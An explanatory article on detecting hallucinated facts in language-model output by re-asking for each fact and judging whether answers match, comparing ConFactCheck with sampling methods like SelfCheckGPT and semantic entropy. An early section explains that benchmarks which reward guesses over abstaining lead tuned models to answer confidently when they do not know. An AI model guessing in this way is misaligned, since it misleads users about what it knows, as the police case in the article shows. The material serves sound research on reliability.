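# Detecting hallucinated facts by asking a language model for them again and judging whether the answers match

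## Hallucinated facts, sampling and judge models

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from a very large body of writing. The text tends to be fluent whether or not it is true. A hallucinated fact is a specific factual statement from a model that is plausible but false, such as a wrong date of birth or a court ruling that no court ever gave. One way to find these statements, without an encyclopedia or search engine, is to ask for the facts again. A checking program takes each fact out of the text, turns it into a question and puts it to a model. A second model then judges whether the new answer matches the old one, and a mismatch counts as a sign of hallucination. How reliable that sign is depends on why language models make errors, and researchers who build detectors disagree about the reasons.

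### Errors about the world

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster dictionary's definition of a hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm. Researchers often use the word more broadly. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes text that contradicts itself or has no reliable grounding.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes a more useful division, between errors of faithfulness and errors of factuality. In its example of a faithfulness error, a user supplies a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. Anyone can catch this error by checking the summary against the passage. In its example of a factuality error,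 the model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, which is wrong about the world, though no supplied document contradicts it. Many papers use the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for roughly the same division. Asking a model for its facts again is a way to look for factuality errors, and "hallucinated fact" here always means an error of that kind.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the word "confabulation" only for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. In their example, a model given identical instructions each time is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and it sometimes names the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). They distinguish confabulations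 from common misconceptions that a model has learned and repeats every time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They argue that producing valid statements is at least as hard as classifying statements as valid or invalid, and they prove that the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate on that classification task. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised one cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage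 should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could in principle teach the model to abstain. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model tuned to do well on such tests will guess, and a guess based on little evidence can easily change when the model answers again.

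### A case of harm and some current rates

Supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv were banned from its Europa League match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, partly because of police intelligence. That intelligence cited a Maccabi match against West Ham United that never took place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, first told MPs that the mistake came from one person's Google search and that the force did not use AI. He later apologised and attributed the fictitious match to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* also reports that the force admitted a hallucination helped to justify the ban.

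The invented match was only one of the faults in the police's case. The radio station This is The Coast reports that the force also overstated the threat from the visiting fans and understated the threat to them. The false statement about the match was short, specific and easy to check, but it still reached a parliamentary committee.

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions across fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

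Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

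The 59% is a share of the questions the model didn't get right, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, or about five wrong answers per hundred questions. The benchmark's makers have also removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday use. But they do show that some of the strongest models available still answer about half the time or more when they should have declined to answer.

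### How a model picks its next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, called decoding, then chooses one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position.

Suppose a model has written "The bridge opened in" and, treating each year as one token, there are only three possible continuations: 1931 with probability 0.5, 1932 with 0.3 and 1934 with 0.2. The simplest way to choose the year is to draw it at random with these probabilities. Over ten runs, 1931 would come up about five times, 1932 three times and 1934 twice.

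Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.2 the exponent is 5, so 0.5 becomes 0.03125, 0.3 becomes 0.00243 and 0.2 becomes 0.00032. Dividing each by their sum, 0.034, gives about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The year 1931 is now about thirteen times as likely as 1932, up from less than twice as likely. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities instead. At 2, they become about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

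Temperature never changes the order of the candidates. If the bridge opened in 1932, a low temperature makes the model give the wrong year more consistently. It also hides the model's uncertainty from anyone who sees only the text. With the same underlying probabilities, two independent draws agree with probability 0.38 at temperature 1 (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) and 0.85 at temperature 0.2.

Two other decoding methods use no randomness. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, as sampling does when the temperature approaches zero. It can miss a more probable sequence that starts with a less likely token. Suppose a model is about to name an architect and gives "John" a probability of 0.6 and "Maria" 0.4. After "John", the probability is spread over many surnames, the most likely of which has 0.3. After "Maria", one surname has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "John" and produces a full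 name with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although the full name starting with "Maria" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Beam decoding extends several partial answers at once and keeps those with the highest combined probability. With a beam of two, it would find Maria. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) uses a beam of five in ConFactCheck, a detector that queries the model once about each fact.

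### Asking again

All consistency checks assume that a model that has learned a fact should give it again when asked. If the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer, it will repeat that answer, and if the training text was good, the answer is probably right. If the probability is scattered over many candidates, as with Kalai's birthday, the second answer will often differ from the first. The checks miss self-consistent errors, in which the model has learned something false and repeats it.

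People usually want to check a whole paragraph rather than a single short answer, so a working detector first has to split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one checkable piece of information. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in Physics and Literature" contains four atomic facts: Curie was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won a prize in Physics, and she won a prize in Literature. Only the last is false, since her other prize was in Chemistry. A single verdict on the whole sentence would either reject three true statements or accept a false one.

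Splitting text into single facts also removes a source of false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues noted that when a model regenerates a whole sentence of a biography, the new sentence often covers a different topic, perhaps profession instead of family. The two sentences then differ without contradicting each other. Asking about one fact keeps the answers on the same topic.

The next step is to compare the answers. Matching them letter by letter doesn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Most recent detectors therefore use a judge model, which is a language model prompted to decide whether two facts match or whether an answer is correct. The detector itself needs only the first kind of judgment. Experimenters need the second to find out which answers were wrong before they can score the detector, and they often have a judge compare the answers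 with a reference answer to save human labour. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for both tasks on their question-answering data, so a systematic error in that model's judgments could affect both the detector's verdicts and the scores they receive.

Detection also depends on how much access one has to the model. Black-box methods use only the model's text output, and many commercial models provide little more than that through an API, the interface by which one program calls another over a network. Other methods use token probabilities or activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally. Reading activations usually requires running the model oneself.

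With black-box access, a user can still estimate the probability of each answer by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In the bridge example, ten samples would give a rough estimate of the hidden probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Farquhar and colleagues used this method with GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities when they ran their experiments. ConFactCheck is only partly black-box. It compares facts using text alone, but its second step, which tests how confident the model was in its new answer, needs token probabilities.

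### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each statement a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct statements. Researchers usually want a measure of performance that does not depend on the threshold, and two are common.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

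AUC-PR (the area under the precision–recall curve) combines precision, the share of flagged statements that are hallucinated, and recall, the share of hallucinated statements that the detector flags. A common way to compute it is to rank the statements from most to least suspicious, note the precision at each hallucinated statement, and average those values.

A detector might rank five statements, from most to least suspicious, as hallucinated, correct, hallucinated, correct, correct. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated statement with a correct one, and the detector puts five pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Precision is 1/1 at the first hallucinated statement and 2/3 at the second, and their average is also 0.83.

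The agreement is a coincidence. It disappears if the mix of correct and hallucinated statements changes but the detector's ability to rank them doesn't. Replacing each correct statement with four copies of itself has this effect, as does doing the same with each hallucinated one.

| Statements | Share hallucinated | AUROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Each correct one four times | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
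| Each hallucinated one four times | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

AUC-PR varies because its baseline, the score a detector would get by guessing, varies with the share of hallucinations in the data. A detector that guesses flags a random selection of statements, which on average contains the same share of hallucinations as the whole set, so its precision stays at that share whatever the threshold. Its AUC-PR therefore equals that share, which is 0.14 in the second row of the table and 0.73 in the third. An AUC-PR of 0.75 would be impressive in the second row but barely better than guessing in the third.

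Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck on answers from the smallest model of Microsoft's Phi-3 family. They report an AUC-PR of 0.69 on NQ Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and 0.63 on WebQA, another set of factual questions. Guessing would score 0.65 on NQ Open and 0.49 on WebQA, because those are the shares of the model's answers that were hallucinated. ConFactCheck therefore beat guessing by 0.14 on WebQA and by 0.04 on NQ Open, even though its score on NQ Open was higher.

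## The case for asking once about each fact at low temperature

Gupta and colleagues designed ConFactCheck for people who can send questions to a language model but cannot retrain it and have no reference work to check its answers against. Other detectors for this situation often have the model generate ten or twenty complete answers to the same question. ConFactCheck instead has it answer one short question about each name or number in the text.

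Checking a text by asking questions about it is older than today's chatbots. People first used it to check summaries, where the checker can consult the original article.

### Questions about a summary

By 2020, programs could write fluent summaries of news articles, but they often got the facts wrong. Researchers usually scored a summary by counting the words and phrases it shared with one written by a person. This is a poor test of accuracy, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves the other words unchanged.

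Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, proposed a metric called QAGS. It generates questions whose answers are names and noun phrases in a summary. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article it was written from. QAGS measures how many words the two answers share and averages this over twenty questions.

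In one example, the summary of a rugby league report says Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. When asked who scored their first try of the season, the answering model gives Sinfield from the summary and Joel Moon from the article. The mismatch shows that the summary contains an error and where it is.

Wang and colleagues compared QAGS with human judgments of 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The correlation was 0.55, against 0.30 for the best of the older scores (1 would be a perfect correlation). On 239 summaries from another collection, whose wording differs more from the articles, the correlation was only 0.17, against 0.13 for the best older score. Asking more questions raised the correlation on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, from 0.42 with five questions to 0.58 with fifty.

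*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes a related metric, FEQA, that follows the same steps. The paper notes that checking names and phrases one at a time makes the verdicts easier to interpret, but that all the questions and answers take a lot of computing.

ConFactCheck uses much the same steps as QAGS to look for errors about the world. There is no article to consult, so a language model has to answer the questions from memory. A mismatch therefore shows only that two answers differ, and the original may be correct, whereas in QAGS a mismatch shows that the summary has departed from its source.

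### Keeping the draft out of sight

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) found in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* that a model can often correct its errors from memory, even though the same memory produced them. In their method, a model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the draft's claims, answers the questions and then writes a revised version. The method is meant to correct errors rather than just detect them, but it relies on the same comparison between a claim and a fresh answer.

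In one of their examples, ChatGPT was asked for politicians born in New York, and its list included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked directly where each of them was born, it answered Chicago and Boston.

Dhuliawala and colleagues measured this effect with Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, on lists of people with a given profession and birthplace. Only about 17% of the names it listed were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly. Recalling where a given person was born is easier than thinking of people born in a given city, but detection requires only the easier task.

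They also tested whether the model should see its draft while it answers. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt. For the lists, the table below shows precision, the share of listed names that were correct. For biographies, it shows FactScore, the percentage of atomic facts that an automatic checker could support from retrieved text.

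| Version | Lists by profession and birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks, which fits the explanation that a model tends to repeat a false statement in its prompt. The evidence for giving each question its own prompt is weaker, because the two-step version did better on one kind of list and the factored version was barely ahead on the other. Some of the improvement in the biographies also came from including fewer facts, with the average falling from 16.6 in the drafts to 11.7 in the factored version.

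Using an extra prompt to compare each new answer with the draft produced a larger gain, raising the biography score from 63.7 to 71.4 with no further loss of facts. ConFactCheck makes this comparison its central step.

On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version also had higher precision with open questions (0.22) than with yes/no questions (0.19). In examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to answer yes to yes/no questions whether the fact in them was right or wrong. Asking "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" instead of "Was Michael Bloomberg born in New York?" avoids proposing an answer to the model.

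*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that generates a question for each claim in a draft and answers it from retrieved documents, fetching more if its confidence in the answer is low. ConFactCheck doesn't retrieve documents, so its checks depend entirely on what the answering model has learned.

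### From a paragraph to a score

ConFactCheck initially assumes that the text is correct and tries to get the same facts from a model again. It first replaces pronouns and similar references with what they refer to, so that "It opened in 1931" becomes "The bridge opened in 1931", and then splits the text into sentences. Without the replacements, a question about the second sentence of a biography might be "When was she born?"

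A tagging program called Stanza then marks the named entities in each sentence, including people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. Each marked phrase becomes a key fact. Gupta and colleagues got similar results when they chose words by part of speech, such as proper nouns and numerals.

For each key fact, a T5 language model fine-tuned for this task receives the fact and its sentence, and writes one question that the fact answers. A language model then receives a new prompt containing only this question and an instruction to answer it. The answering model therefore does not have access to the original text, although the wording of the question usually reveals other facts from the same sentence.

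The model answers at temperature 0, or with beam decoding in the version that scored best. It can be the model that wrote the text or a different one. In most of their experiments, Gupta and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small open models from Meta and Alibaba, and had each model check its own answers. When the two models checked each other's answers on NQ Open and WebQA, the AUC-PR changed by at most 0.03 in all four comparisons.

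Finally, GPT-4.1-mini, the judge model, marks each pair of original and regenerated facts 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.

The paper's main example is the sentence "Argentina won the World Cup in the years, 1978, 1986 and 2006." Argentina did win in 1978 and 1986, but its third title came in 2022.

| Key fact | Regenerated fact | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Argentina | 0 |
| World Cup | FIFA World Cup | 0 |
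| 1978, 1986 and 2006 | 1978, 1986 and 2022 | 1 |

The word-overlap measure in QAGS would work poorly here. The two lists of years share three of their four words, so they would score 0.75 out of 1 even though one contains the error. A judge model can recognise that a single different year makes the lists disagree. The flag still covers all three years, because the tagger treated them as one key fact, and a reader has to compare the lists to see that 2006 is the problem.

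The score for a sentence is the average of its marks:

sentence score = sum of the marks ÷ number of key facts in the sentence

The World Cup sentence scores 1/3 at this stage, and a passage gets the average of its sentence scores. Each sentence score is itself an average, so one false fact produces a score of 1/2 in a sentence with two key facts but only 1/10 in a sentence with ten. The marks for individual facts are therefore more useful for finding isolated errors in long sentences.

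### Why one answer might be enough

In the earlier bridge example, the model's probabilities were 0.5 for 1931, 0.3 for 1932 and 0.2 for 1934. Many samples would show that 1931 is the most likely answer, but a single answer at temperature 0 gives that year.

This is useful if the original text was a random draw. Gupta and colleagues generated the original answers in their question-answering experiments at temperature 1. The text about the bridge would then contain 1931 half the time and match the regenerated fact. Otherwise it would contain 1932 or 1934, and the judge would mark a mismatch.

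If the bridge opened in 1931, the detector accepts every correct answer and flags every wrong one, but if it opened in 1932, the detector accepts 1931, the most common wrong answer, and flags the correct one. Asking once therefore works to the extent that the model's most likely answer is true. More samples would show more precisely how likely the model is to answer 1931, but they would not show that 1931 is wrong.

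The argument changes if the original text was also generated at temperature 0, because there was no unlucky draw to detect. The same model would give the same answer to the same prompt, so a mismatch can arise only if a direct question produces a different answer from the paragraph's, as in the lists of politicians, or if a different model answers.

A match also doesn't show how likely the model was to give that answer, which repeated sampling would estimate. The regenerated answer is 1931 whether the model gives that year a probability of 0.5 or 0.99. ConFactCheck tries to recover this information from the token probabilities.

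### Testing the model's confidence

For each regenerated fact that matches the original, ConFactCheck takes the model's scores for the five most likely tokens and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Most of the probability should be on one token when the model is confident, and it should be spread more evenly across the five when the model is guessing.

ConFactCheck decides between these cases with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether a set of numbers could have come from a particular distribution. Here, the test compares the numbers with a uniform distribution, which Gupta and colleagues use to represent a model with no preference. If the test finds a significant difference at the 5% level, ConFactCheck accepts the match and leaves the mark at 0. Otherwise, it changes the mark to 1.

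This step can only add flags. It may catch a wrong guess that the model happened to repeat, but it cannot remove the flag from a correct fact that the judge marked as a mismatch.

Gupta and colleagues measured the AUC-PR with and without the step on NQ Open, WebQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Data | Llama 3.1: matching only | Llama 3.1: with confidence test | Qwen2.5: matching only | Qwen2.5: with confidence test |
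|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WebQA | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The reported relative gains are 5% to 18% for Llama 3.1 and 1% to 5% for Qwen2.5. The scores have no error ranges, so the gain of 0.01 for Qwen2.5 on NQ Open could easily be chance. The gain of 0.10 for Llama 3.1 on WebQA is harder to dismiss as chance.

A hypothetical example in the paper's appendix shows how the extra flags can raise a true sentence's score. The sentence to check is that Argentina won the FIFA World Cup in 2022, which is true. One generated question is when Argentina won the World Cup, and the model lists all three of its winning years. The judge marks this as a mismatch with "2022". The confidence test then overturns the match on "Argentina", so two of the three facts are flagged and the sentence scores 2/3, twice what the false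 sentence about 2006 scored from matching alone.

### What the test does with five probabilities

For every value x, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of observed numbers at or below x with the share that the reference distribution predicts. The largest difference is called D. The p-value is the probability of getting a D at least that large if the numbers came from the reference distribution, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

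The test normally uses a sample of observations, such as the heights of a hundred people, to learn about a distribution that can't be observed directly. The five numbers in ConFactCheck are the probabilities themselves, not a sample from which to infer them.

The test also comes in two forms, and the paper doesn't specify which one ConFactCheck uses. The one-sample form compares the numbers with a theoretical distribution, and the two-sample form compares them with another set of numbers. SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, runs either form from the same function, depending on the input. According to its documentation, both are valid only for continuous distributions.

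The choice of form matters a great deal. The calculations below, which are not from Gupta and colleagues, apply each form to a one-token answer.

In a two-sided, one-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing five numbers with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, D must exceed about 0.563 to be significant at the 0.05 level. This threshold comes from the 0.025 column of the table in University of York's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov One-Sided Test*, since a two-sided test at 0.05 allows half of that on each side.

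Suppose the five tokens have equal probabilities of 0.2, the clearest case of guessing. All five probabilities are at or below 0.2, but only a fifth of them would be under the reference distribution, so D is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The difference is significant, so ConFactCheck would accept the answer as confident.

Now suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which clearly favour one token. D is only 0.5, and under SciPy's continuous `kstwo` distribution the probability of a gap at least that large is 0.112. The difference is not significant, so ConFactCheck would flag the answer.

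These results are reversed because "uniform" can mean two things here. The intended question is whether the five tokens are equally likely, but the one-sample test checks whether the five numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Five equal numbers are not spread out at all.

The two-sample form can compare the probabilities with five copies of 0.2, which is closer to the intended question. D is then the share of the probabilities above 0.2 or the share below it, whichever is larger. Because the five probabilities average 0.2, at most four can be on the same side of 0.2, so D cannot exceed 0.8.

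For small samples, SciPy can compute an exact p-value. If two sets of five numbers came from the same distribution, there would be 252 equally likely ways for them to interleave when sorted together. Twenty of these give a D of at least 0.8, so the smallest possible p-value is 20/252, or about 0.079. Because this is above 0.05, ConFactCheck would flag every one-token answer, however confident the model was.

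The table below also includes entropy for comparison, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread. With five tokens, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one token has all the probability, to 2.32 bits, when all five are equally likely.

| Probabilities of the five tokens | Entropy (bits) | One-sample test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.32 | D = 0.79, accepted | D = 0.8, flagged |
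| 0.50, 0.47, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.21 | D = 0.59, accepted | D = 0.6, flagged |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.79 | D = 0.50, flagged | D = 0.6, flagged |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 2.32 | D = 0.80, accepted | D = 0, flagged |

Entropy ranks the four cases sensibly, but neither form of the test does. The one-sample form flags a one-token answer only if the most likely token has a probability above about 0.44, the second above 0.24 and the third above 0.04. It accepts a near tie between two tokens, as in the second row.

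Both forms would flag the bridge answer, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This helps if the bridge opened in 1932, because the matching step accepted 1931, which would be wrong. If the bridge opened in 1931, matching had already separated the right answers from the wrong ones, so the extra flags fall on right answers.

Many names and dates are longer than one token, and the paper doesn't explain how ConFactCheck combines the probabilities from several positions. If it simply pooled them, a two-token answer would supply ten numbers, and the threshold for the one-sample test would fall to about 0.409. But ten numbers that average 0.2 always give a D of at least 0.417, so the test would accept every two-token answer. It would also accept every longer answer.

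The two-sample form does better with a pooled two-token answer. It compares the answer's ten probabilities with ten copies of 0.2, and the result is significant if at least seven of the ten are on the same side of 0.2. If the model assigns a high probability to both tokens, eight of the probabilities are below 0.2, and the answer passes. If each token has a runner-up above 0.2, only six are below it, and the test flags the answer. But the test only counts how many probabilities are on each side, so it can't distinguish a token with a probability of 0.24 and four alternatives at 0.19 from a token with 0.96 and four alternatives at 0.01.

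Rescaling the five probabilities can also make an uncertain model look confident, whichever test follows. Suppose a model gives its preferred surname a probability of 0.30 and the next four surnames 0.01 each, with the remaining 0.66 spread over thousands of others. Rescaling raises the preferred surname's probability to 0.30 ÷ 0.34, or 0.88, even though the model would choose a different surname 70% of the time at temperature 1.

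The measured gains suggest that the step captures some real information, whatever form the test took. But someone who rebuilt ConFactCheck from the paper's description alone could easily build a different detector. They would need to check the released code to see what form the test takes and how it handles longer answers.

Other methods use the same probabilities more directly. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) examines how entropy varies across the tokens of an answer instead of only its average. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) feeds the log-probabilities of the top twenty tokens at each position into a small neural network, which learns how the confidence expressed in those probabilities tends to be off. Like ConFactCheck, both methods use the probabilities to detect doubt and don't need the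 model's internal activations. HALT has to be trained on examples, which ConFactCheck avoids by using a fixed threshold.

### Greedy and beam decoding

The argument for asking once depends on the regenerated fact being the model's most probable answer. Greedy decoding can miss that answer when it is longer than one token, as in the earlier example of the architect's name.

Gupta and colleagues compared greedy decoding with beam decoding, using a beam width of five. For Llama 3.1, beam decoding raised the AUC-PR from 0.70 to 0.73 on NQ Open, from 0.81 to 0.83 on HotpotQA and from 0.62 to 0.66 on WebQA. For Qwen2.5, it raised the scores on the same datasets from 0.79 to 0.80, from 0.82 to 0.84 and from 0.66 to 0.71, respectively. On WebQA, beam decoding improved Qwen2.5's score more than the confidence test did.

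They credit the gains to the wider search, but the scores stayed at 0.86 and 0.85 on WikiBio, a set of biographies written by the older model GPT-3.

Asking once with beam decoding also takes more computing than it sounds, because the model has to extend five partial answers at the same time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Users who would accept slightly lower scores to save computing can use greedy decoding instead.

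### Cost, repeatability and access

The method calls a language model once for each key fact and once more for the judge. This averaged 3.8 calls on NQ Open, while SelfCheckGPT, a well-known detector that relies on random samples, used 20 samples in the same comparison. The reduction in calls is largest for short answers. A long biography with 60 key facts would need 60 questions, although a program could send them all at the same time.

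Gupta and colleagues also present repeatability as an advantage. The answering model should regenerate the same facts each time, so users don't have to fix a random seed to get stable scores. But rerunning the check won't correct its mistakes, because a false fact that matched the first time will match again.

Gupta and colleagues claim that the method needs no training, in the sense that users don't have to collect labelled examples of hallucinations or adapt the detector to their subject. Several of its components did need training, including the question generator and the tagger. The tagger also limits which languages the method can work in, because many languages lack good tools for recognising names. They tested it only in English.

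The last claimed advantage is that the method judges each fact separately. A user can see which phrase was flagged and what the model answered when asked again. Seeing "2022" next to "2006", for example, is more useful than a warning about the whole sentence.

The main practical obstacle is access to token probabilities. When a commercial model doesn't provide them, Gupta and colleagues recommend passing its text to an open model, which can answer the questions and supply the probabilities. Their trials with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 suggest that using a different model to answer the questions reduces accuracy only slightly when the two models are similar in size. The trials do not show how well a small open model can check a much more knowledgeable one. If the small model has never learned a fact, its answer may differ from a correct original, which ConFactCheck will then flag.

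## The case for many random samples

The text of a single answer at temperature 0 does not show whether another answer was nearly as likely. Researchers who favour sampling therefore have the model answer the same question many times with some randomness and measure how much the answers differ.

### Comparing one text with twenty others

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. Lionel Messi's name probably appears many times in a model's training text, so the model gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, and whichever one it picks is likely to be wrong. If it writes about John Smith twenty times, the professions should vary.

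They had GPT-3 write a main passage about each of 238 people and topics at temperature 0. It then wrote 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1. In the variant that worked best, a judge model receives one sentence from the main passage together with one of the samples, and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score is the average over the N samples:

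score of a sentence = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N

A sentence scores 0.7 if 6 of the 20 samples support it and 14 do not. The other four variants replace the judge with a sentence-similarity measure, multiple-choice questions, word counts across the samples, or a small model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction.

Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so random guessing would give an AUC-PR of 0.73. The judge variant scored 0.93 and the small entailment model 0.925. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 0.875 at best, so comparing samples detected errors better even when the probabilities were available. One likely reason is that token probabilities also depend on wording. If a fact can be phrased in several ways, the model can give each phrasing a low probability even when it would state the same fact every time.

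A harder test left out the passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely and counted only major errors as hallucinations. The judge variant's score fell from 0.93 to 0.53, compared with 0.30 for guessing. The variant still ranked sentences much better than chance, but its first score was high partly because most sentences in the data set were wrong.

SelfCheckGPT never prompts the model for a particular fact, so a sample can fail to support a sentence just because it covers other facts. A model might correctly give a chemist's birthplace when asked but mention it in only 5 of 20 biographies. The other 15 would count against the true sentence and give it a score of 0.75.

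### Sorting answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, avoids this problem by starting from a question. The model answers it ten times at temperature 1. A second model then groups the answers into clusters, putting two together only if each entails the other. "She was born in Warsaw" entails "She was born in Poland", but the reverse doesn't hold, so they go into different clusters.

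The last step measures how widely the answers are spread over the clusters:

semantic entropy = −(sum of p(c) × ln p(c) over all clusters c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning c. It can be estimated from the token probabilities or, for black-box models, from the share of answers that fall in the cluster. With natural logarithms, the entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when all the answers have the same meaning and rises as their meanings vary more.

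Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, queries from Google searches, and arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations, and 0.698 for a method that shows the model its own alternative answers and asks whether the main one is true.

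The averages for the different model families and sizes were all between 0.78 and 0.81. The test counted every wrong answer as an error, including those a model repeats each time, which semantic entropy isn't designed to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

### Regenerating the claims in a biography

Like ConFactCheck, their version for longer texts turns each claim into questions and has the model answer them afresh. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, then listed the factual claims in each biography, 150 in total. The researchers checked the claims by hand and found 45 to be false.

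For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might have answered. Its instructions were to avoid yes/no questions and not to mention specific facts from the claim. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt for these answers included the preceding part of the biography, which ConFactCheck leaves out.

The entropy for each question covers four answers, the three new ones and the original claim. A short answer and a full claim rarely entail each other, so the clustering rule is looser here. Two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the question receives the maximum entropy. The claim's final score is the average entropy of its six questions.

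| How the four answers split | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All four agree | 0 |
| Three against one | 0.56 |
| Two against two | 0.69 |
| Two agree, the others each differ | 1.04 |
| All four differ | 1.39 |

For a three-to-one split, the calculation is −(0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25) = 0.56.

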